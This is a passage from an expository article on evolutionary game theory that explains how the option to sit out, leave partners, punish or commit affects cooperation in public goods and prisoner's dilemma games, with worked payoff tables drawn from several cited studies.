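Because many defectors stay away, cooperators meet fewer of them and can gain without recognising anyone. A moderate difference between the two groups' willingness to take part raises total earnings, but cooperators earn more than defectors only if the difference is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that cooperators came out ahead in the 1993 experiment only under some conditions.

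This advantage depends on defectors being too pessimistic. In the last column, a defector who realised that cooperators accept every game would always play, and would average $1.80. In an evolutionary model, such defectors would spread. Projection may therefore explain how people behave in a laboratory, but it may not protect cooperators in the long run.

There is good evidence that people project their own choices onto others. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied a game in which one of two people must bear a cost so that both benefit. Each should do the opposite of what she expects the other to do. In studies with more than 1,000 participants, people instead tended to expect others to choose as they did.

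### Sitting out a round and coming back

People who meet repeatedly can respond to what happened last time instead of relying on appearances or projection. Batali and Kitcher examine how this might work in *Evolution of Altruism in Optional and Compulsory Games* (1995). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish two kinds of optional game. In a semi-optional game, a player can only cooperate, defect or stay out. In a fully optional game, she can also signal which opponents she is willing to play with. Kitcher often thinks of staying out as doing something alone. For example, a baboon may groom itself instead of trading grooming with a partner that might do a sloppy job.

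Batali and Kitcher considered only a small set of strategies, so it remained unclear which would do best if players could use any strategy of a given complexity. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, searched a much larger set. In their main simulations, groups of three repeatedly play a public goods game. In each round, a player can contribute, defect or sit out for an income σ, and her choice depends only on how many players contributed and how many defected in the previous round. This allows 59,049 strategies. Players occasionally take an action they did not intend.

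In repeated games with the option to sit out, cooperation rose to about 94 percent, even when the population started with only defectors. Repeated games without the option produced little cooperation. One-shot games with the option stayed below 40 percent, even at the most favourable values of r and σ. Chen and colleagues keep r below 2 in the repeated game, so in a single round each contribution returns less to the contributor than they put in, even when only two people play. The result therefore cannot be explained by smaller groups, which is how loners help cooperators in one-shot games.

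Two kinds of strategy occupied the population about 90 percent of the time. Both contribute as long as everyone else does. After a single defection, one defects for a round, sits out the next and then contributes again, while the other sits out first and then defects. A close variant of one of them accounted for most of the remaining time.

To see why this deters defection, suppose that r = 1.4 and a contribution is one unit. Three contributors earn 0.4 each per round. If one of them defects, she earns 0.93 in that round, a gain of 0.53. What she loses afterwards depends on how the group responds:

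| Response to a defection | Offender's later loss | Is defecting worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects for one round | 0.40 | Yes |
| Everyone defects for one round and sits out one, σ = 0.1 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 | No |
| Everyone defects for one round and sits out one, σ = 0.3 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | Yes |

For a group of n players, one round of defection is enough to deter an offender only if r is at least 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.5 for three players. Adding a round out lowers this to 3n/(2n + 1), or about 1.29, provided that

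σ ≤ (2n + 1)r/n − 3.

At r = 1.4, σ can therefore be at most about 0.27.

A second round of defection would hurt the offender even more than a round of sitting out, since nobody would receive σ. But players who remember only the last round can't coordinate this. If everyone has just defected, they can't tell whether the punishment has just begun or should now end. Sitting out solves this because it looks different from defecting. Players with longer memories can punish for two rounds in a compulsory game, and Chen and colleagues suggest that having more possible actions can make up for a short memory.

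Chen and colleagues also removed strategies from the simulation to see how much each contributed to cooperation. Without the successful strategies described above, cooperation fell from 94 to 72 percent. It fell to 40 percent when they also removed strategies that differed from those in only one response. Cooperation held up much better when players had trouble sitting out, remaining high even if nine out of ten attempts failed and players had to repeat their previous action.

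With this kind of refusal, the whole group stops playing, including those who did nothing wrong, and then starts again together, so it does not help cooperators find one another. It helps because each player expects to lose two rounds of cooperation after a defection. A high σ weakens that threat, just as it reduces what a defector loses from refusal in the model of Priklopil and colleagues.

Players may also withdraw because they are disappointed with their earnings, without tracking what others do. *Defensive withdrawal or benefit radiation* (2025) models this in a public goods game where players learn how often to take part by comparing their payoffs with an aspiration level. Cooperation is most common when players aspire to the highest payoff that a cooperator could earn. With lower aspirations, cooperators protect themselves by withdrawing, which forms a barrier against defectors, while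 with higher ones, clusters of cooperators benefit more from one another and expand. The best participation rate in this model therefore depends on how the game has been going for each player.

### Leaving for good, and whom a defector meets next

A player may also leave a bad partner permanently and look for a better one. Chen and colleagues point out that this differs from sitting out, because cooperators who leave defectors but stay with each other end up playing mostly with cooperators.

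Defectors can leave their partners too. A defector who can find a new partner for every round never has to face anyone she has exploited. If almost everyone else cooperates, she earns 3 in nearly every round, while the cooperators earn 2. The option to leave therefore can't by itself keep the first few defectors out.

But as defectors become more common, they run short of people to exploit. Cooperators who have found each other stay together, so most of them are not looking for a partner, whereas defectors are looking all the time. Suppose that players leave any partner who defects, even if they defect themselves, and that everyone without a partner finds one before the next round. Two cooperators have a 90 percent chance of staying together after each round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the long-run averages for a given mix of players are as follows:

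| Cooperators in the population | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among those looking for a partner | 4% | 7% | 24% | 59% | 91% |
| Cooperator's payoff per round | −0.15 | 0.23 | 1.28 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Defector's payoff per round | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.77 | 2.74 |

Cooperators do better than defectors when they make up between about 9 and 91 percent of the population. If cooperators start above 9 percent, they settle at about 91 percent, and the remaining defectors survive by exploiting people who are between partners. If cooperators start below 9 percent, they spend too much time discovering that their partners are defectors, and they disappear.

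The general condition is simple. Let m be the number of games between a cooperator and a defector, as a share of the number there would be if everyone changed partners every round. The difference in payoffs is then

P_C − P_D = (b − c) − bm.

If m = 1, this is −c, as in the ordinary well-mixed population. Cooperators do better than defectors if leaving prevents more than a fraction c/b of these games, which is one third here.

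Time spent searching for a new partner also limits defectors, and can keep out even the first few. Suppose that finding a partner takes one round, in which the player earns nothing. A defector among cooperators can then exploit someone only every other round, and averages 1.5 per round. Cooperators also lose a round when a partnership ends, but their partnerships last ten rounds on average, so they still average about 1.8. Defectors earn less than cooperators here only if the average search takes more than about 0.6 of a round.

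This partly supports the argument against constant play. When people never have to wait between partners, cooperators can still gain a lot by leaving defectors, but they can't keep out the first few defectors, who find someone new to exploit in nearly every round. A long enough wait can keep them out, because defectors have to wait more often than cooperators. Cooperators would lose this advantage if everyone missed the same share of rounds at random. The advantage is also smaller if players receive σ while they search, because they then lose less by having to find a new partner.

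Things are harder for cooperators when every defector they drop immediately gets another partner. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, model this in a network where players swap partners in ways that keep everyone's number of partners the same. They start with one cooperator among defectors and compare three rules:

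| How a player replaces a defecting partner | Does being choosier help if only cooperators can do this? | Does it help if defectors can do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| She links to someone at random | Yes | No |
| She links to someone at random, who then decides which partner to drop | Yes | Yes |
| She links to a partner of one of her cooperating partners | Yes | Yes |

Changing partners regardless of how they behave makes it harder for cooperators to spread than in a fixed network, because it breaks up groups of cooperators. Dropping defectors can more than make up for this. But if defectors can also drop one another and replacements are random, defectors meet new cooperators, and cooperators become less likely to spread as both sides get choosier. The other two rules still help because they make cooperators more likely to end up together.

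Cooperation did best when players had about 14 to 18 partners each. With few partners, a single defector can badly damage a small group of cooperators before they drop her. With more partners, cooperators can absorb the loss and have more fellow cooperators through whom to find a replacement. With too many, the first cooperators are so outnumbered by defecting partners that they have trouble forming a group.

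## Where freedom to stay out is not enough

A loner gives up the public good and in return is unaffected by what happens to the people who share it. This isn't possible with some goods. A country that doesn't help cut emissions gets the same climate as the countries that do, and nobody can exclude it.

### Goods nobody can leave

Suppose that five people can contribute to a good, that r = 3, and that anyone who stays out earns a private income of σ = 0.5. The payoffs depend on whether people who stay out still get a share of the good:

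| Other people contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Take part and defect | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Stay out, without a share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay out, with a share | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

In the ordinary optional game, people leave when few others contribute and return when many do. If people who stay out still get a share of what the contributions produce, staying out is always the best choice, so they have no reason to return. Contributors get back only 0.6 of each unit they put in, however many people stay out. Everyone therefore stays out and gets only the private income of 0.5, instead of the 2 they could have had. Without the private income, staying out is the same as defecting, and the game is in effect compulsory.

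Letting people choose whether to join a group may not be enough to sustain cooperation, even when the group can exclude them. In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) simulated groups whose members knew one another's reputations. Cooperation did not last when anyone could join, but it did when every member had to approve a newcomer. A group cannot vote to exclude anyone from the benefits of a stable climate, so the remaining option there is to leave defectors worse off, for example by punishing them.

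### How loners let punishers in

Many people will give up some of their own payoff to punish someone who does not contribute, but this creates a second free-rider problem. A cooperator who leaves the punishing to others enjoys the same public good and keeps the payoff that punishers give up. Punishers also have trouble becoming established, because a lone punisher among defectors has many people to punish.

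In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found that the option to stay out can solve the second difficulty. In their main example, five members of a population of 100 are invited to each game, with r = 3 and σ = 1. Punishers contribute one unit, then pay 0.3 units to fine each defector in their group one unit. Players tend to imitate those who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random.

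A lone punisher in a group with four defectors pays 1 to contribute and 1.2 to punish, gets 0.6 from the pool, and ends up with −1.6. Most defectors are in other groups and earn nothing, so she does much worse than they do. Among loners, she has nobody to punish, so her strategy can start to spread as easily as ordinary cooperation. Once punishers are common, a lone defector who meets four of them gets 2.4 from the pool, pays 4 in fines and also ends up with −1.6.

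When random switches are rare, a new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The long-run result therefore depends on the chance that a single newcomer takes over:

| Current population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 8% |
| Defectors | Loner | 25% |
| Loners | Cooperator | 7% |
| Loners | Punisher | 7% |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 1% |
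| Cooperators | Punisher | 1% |

The other possible takeovers hardly ever happen. Cooperators and punishers earn the same when there are no defectors, so either can replace the other only by luck. A population of loners is equally likely to give way to cooperators or to punishers. If cooperators take over, defectors soon replace them, loners replace the defectors, and punishers can then take over from the loners. A period of punishment lasts about nine times as long as a period of cooperation without it.

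In a compulsory game there are no loners to replace the defectors, so the population gets stuck with them. Hauert and colleagues report the following shares of time. The average payoffs follow from these shares if one ignores the short periods of change:

| | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 |
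| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.26 |
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 1.81 |
| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% | 1.56 |

Punishment thus lets people earn far more than the loner's income, which is the long-run average under the replicator equation when participation is voluntary but there is no punishment. But punishment is less effective when it is used to force people to take part. If punishers also fine loners, a punisher who arrives among loners lowers her own payoff by fining them, and her chance of taking over falls from 7 percent to 0.5 percent.

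Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes little difference, because punishers, cooperators and defectors are rarely present at the same time. The results also hold for other values of r and σ. When players often switch strategies at random, punishers still do best in the optional game, but they can also prevail in the compulsory game. The advantage of optional play is therefore clearest when random switches are rare.

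James Fowler argued in 2005 that optional participation allows punishment to evolve. But in his model, a lone cooperator could produce the public good, and punishers could fine cooperators for not punishing even when there were no defectors to punish. Hauert and colleagues later removed both assumptions. They used a finite population because the corrected model gives no clear result for an infinite one.

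In one experiment, people could choose between a public goods game with punishment and one without. Most came to prefer the game with punishment, usually after a few rounds. This suggests that people will accept punishment voluntarily, though the choice was between two games rather than between playing and staying out.

An institution can punish defectors in place of individual players. According to *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, even modest fines can establish cooperation permanently if participation is optional, because the fines only have to stop defectors from returning after loners have replaced them. The option to stay out makes little difference when institutions reward contributors instead.

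Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example of a good nobody can opt out of, where they expect defection to be widespread. But the players in their model meet anonymously and only once, while governments know one another and negotiate for decades. The model is therefore better evidence about why punishment might not start by itself than about whether governments could agree on it.

### When a few contributors are not enough

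Punishers can replace loners in this model because two contributors earn as much per person as five. Each gets back 3 for every unit they put in, whatever the group's size. Many projects need more than two people.

Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd examined this assumption in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?* (2009) and found that optional participation favours cooperation only for some payoffs. They considered goods that become more or less productive as more people contribute, and goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. They also varied whether free riding or staying out has the higher payoff.

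A lighthouse shows why. Suppose that each contribution is worth 0.6 to every participant, however many there are. If all participants contribute, each earns the following:

| Participants | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided good, r = 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good that everyone can use in full | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |

With a loner's income of 1, two or three contributors do worse than the loners around them, so neither cooperators nor punishers can easily get started. A player also loses 0.4 by contributing, whatever the group's size, so small groups no longer favour cooperators over defectors. The option to stay out therefore no longer helps punishment to become common. Once common, punishers could still resist defectors, because a defector among four punishers would end up with −1.6, as before.

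The order of payoffs also matters, because members of a group of defectors have no reason to leave if they earn more than loners.

Competition between groups may also change the result. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment* finds that in relatively large groups, optional participation can produce more cooperation than compulsory participation, but only for a certain range of loner's incomes. Above that range, cooperation drops sharply. In small groups, optional participation does not produce more cooperation at any level of loner's income.

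### When anyone can punish anyone

In the model by Hauert and colleagues, only contributors can punish. But in experiments, people who contribute little sometimes punish those who contribute a lot, which is called antisocial punishment. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) therefore lets every player punish. Each player cooperates, defects or stays out as a loner, and also chooses which of these three types to punish, if any. This gives 24 strategies instead of four.

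They calculated the long-run shares for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, with groups of five from a population of 100. The factor r ranged from 1 to 5, the cost of punishing from 0 to 5, and the fine from one to five times that cost. The averages were:

| | Nobody can punish | Only cooperators can punish, and only defectors | Anyone can punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 34% | 87% | 34% |
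| Defect | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Stay out | 48% | 8% | 37% |

When everyone can punish, cooperation falls back to its level without punishment, and defection is more common than before. Loners can now protect themselves against cooperators by punishing them. Suppose two cooperators are grouped with three loners who punish them, with r = 3, σ = 1, a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3. Each cooperator earns 2 from the game but loses 3 in fines, ending with −1, while each loner is left with 0.4. Defectors can likewise protect themselves by punishing loners. The cycle can therefore stop at any of the three choices instead of only at cooperation.

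Cooperation was below one half for more than 98 percent of the payoff combinations. The exceptions tended to have a high r and very weak punishment; strong fines protect whatever strategy is already common. Where cooperation exceeded 65 percent, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall.

The option to stay out still keeps some cooperation going under these assumptions. In a compulsory version with all the punishment strategies, Rand and Nowak find that selection never favours cooperation over defection, and that defectors who punish cooperators are always the most common type. When players can stay out, punishment adds nothing to cooperation on average.

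These results depend on what loners can do. García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, find that even when defectors can punish cooperators, selection favours cooperation again if loners cannot punish cooperators and cannot be punished themselves. If defectors could punish loners, they could keep them from taking over. Under both conditions, defectors who punish cooperators have no protection against loners, the players most likely to replace them, and cooperators can still replace loners.

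Which version is more realistic depends on whether people who stay out of a project punish its members. Rand and Nowak tested this in two online experiments with groups of four and a multiplier of r = 2. Participants could decline the game and receive 50 cents, or join with 40 cents and choose how much to contribute. They also played a compulsory game with new partners.

In the first experiment, with 73 people in the relevant condition, those who had declined the optional game contributed significantly less in the compulsory one. In the second, 196 people could pay to punish others in the compulsory game, and those who had declined the optional game spent significantly more on punishing the highest contributors. This fits the idea that loners are hostile to cooperators. But the loners punished in a game they had to join, so the experiment does not show that they would punish cooperators after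 staying out.

In a field experiment with an optional game, however, low contributors did most of the antisocial punishment, while loners mostly avoided every kind of involvement. Punishment also worked better when participation was compulsory, contrary to what Hauert and colleagues predicted. The claim that loners help punishment emerge therefore has more support in theory than in the available experiments.

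### When people who stay out affect the game

Even if loners never punish anyone, they may help or harm a project they have not joined. Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto (2024), in *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation*, give the example of a bridge between two villages. People who cross by boat may help maintain the bridge anyway, or they may damage it.

In their model, each loner receives σ and adds an amount e to the pool, which the participants divide. If e is negative, the loner does damage. Both σ and e range from −1 to 1. Groups of five come from an infinite well-mixed population, r is 3, and nobody can punish.

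Cooperation lasts only if σ is positive and e is zero or positive, apart from a slightly wider range when players often switch strategies at random. Even help from loners can be a problem, because defectors can live on it. Without cooperators, defectors and loners settle into a stable mix in which loners make up σ/(σ + e) of the population. Cooperators can enter it only if loners exceed the 46 percent at which contributing becomes profitable:

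| Loner's income σ | Loner's effect on the pool e | Loners in the mix | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% | No |

When e is positive and cooperation lasts, the three strategies settle at constant shares instead of cycling. Every strategy then earns σ, the loner's income, so the loners' help to the pool does not raise anyone's income above that level.

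If loners do damage, a few cooperators cannot spread and replace them, however slight the damage is. This result partly reflects the payoff formula of Khatun and colleagues, in which a player who participates alone receives σ but bears the damage done by the four loners in the group. When almost everyone is a loner, nearly every player who participates does so alone, so the damage term determines whether cooperators can spread.

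Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, add punishers and use a finite population. Someone who turns up alone simply receives σ. The other assumptions follow Hauert and colleagues, with groups of five, a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3 for imposing it. With r = 3, the most common strategies are:

| | Each loner removes 1 from the pool | No effect | Each loner adds 1 to the pool |
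|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | Loners, 85% | Punishers, 86% | Punishers, 88% |
| σ = 0.5 | Punishers | Punishers, 86% | Defectors, 100% |

In the upper left case, two punishers in a group with three loners create a pool of 6 with their contributions, but the loners reduce it to 3. Each punisher nets 0.5, half of what a loner earns. Punishers therefore have trouble spreading at first, though they still account for 13 percent of the time. At σ = 1, they need r above 3 to be in the majority when loners subtract 1 each from the pool, compared with about 2 when loners have no effect and about 1.4 when they add 1 each.

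In the lower right case, defectors persist because loners help them. In a group of two defectors and three loners, each defector receives 1.5, three times a loner's income. A single loner among four defectors still earns more than they do, because her help gives each of them only 0.25, but defectors gain the advantage as loners become common. Song and colleagues find that punishers can then dominate only if σ exceeds about 0.6.

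Damage can have the opposite effect. If σ is slightly negative, loners normally cannot replace defectors, who earn zero. But when each loner removes 1 from the pool, a single loner leaves each of four defectors with −0.25, so staying out for −0.2 is still better than defecting. Punishers can remain the most common type until σ falls to about −0.3.

Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 random combinations of payoffs for each of six cases, which differed in whether the loners' income, σ, was positive or negative and whether loners helped, harmed or had no effect. When σ was negative, defectors nearly always took over. A positive income for loners is therefore the most important condition, but it does not guarantee that punishers will succeed.

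### Promising to cooperate and then leaving

People can also agree to cooperate before they play. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, study such agreements in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each player first decides whether to accept a commitment. If both accept, it takes effect and each player's payoff falls by ε. Each player then cooperates, defects or leaves, and this choice can depend on whether the commitment took effect. This gives 18 strategies. If either player leaves, both receive σ, which ranges from 0 to 1. The population has 100 members, and selection is weak.

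The commitment is not binding. Players are slightly more willing to accept it when they are free to leave than in the compulsory game, unless σ is very high. But this does not produce more cooperation, which falls to almost nothing as soon as the commitment costs anything. As σ rises, more players leave.

Song and Han then add an institution that pays a reward u to players who keep their commitment. Under a strict rule, only committed players who cooperate receive it. Under a flexible rule, committed players who leave receive it too. If both players commit, one who then leaves under the flexible rule gets σ − ε + u, while a player who leaves without committing gets σ. Committing just to leave is therefore profitable whenever u is greater than ε. Under the strict rule, a player who does this gets ε less than one who leaves without committing.

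When σ = 0.1, the strict rule produces widespread cooperation once u exceeds about 0.75, even though a u of 0.75 covers only three quarters of the cost of cooperating. The most successful players cooperate when there is a commitment and otherwise defect or leave. As σ rises, players who commit and then defect become rarer, while these conditional cooperators remain common. Under the flexible rule, a higher σ instead makes players who commit and leave more common and conditional cooperators rarer.

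The strict rule generally produces more cooperation but does not always make people better off. When σ is high and u is at most 0.5, total payoffs are often higher under the flexible rule. Two cooperators earn 1 each before the commitment cost, two defectors earn nothing, and players who leave earn σ. If σ is 0.9, defectors who are persuaded to leave get most of what they could have gained by cooperating. A high commitment cost shifts the advantage back to the strict rule and can leave the population with a net loss even when most players cooperate.
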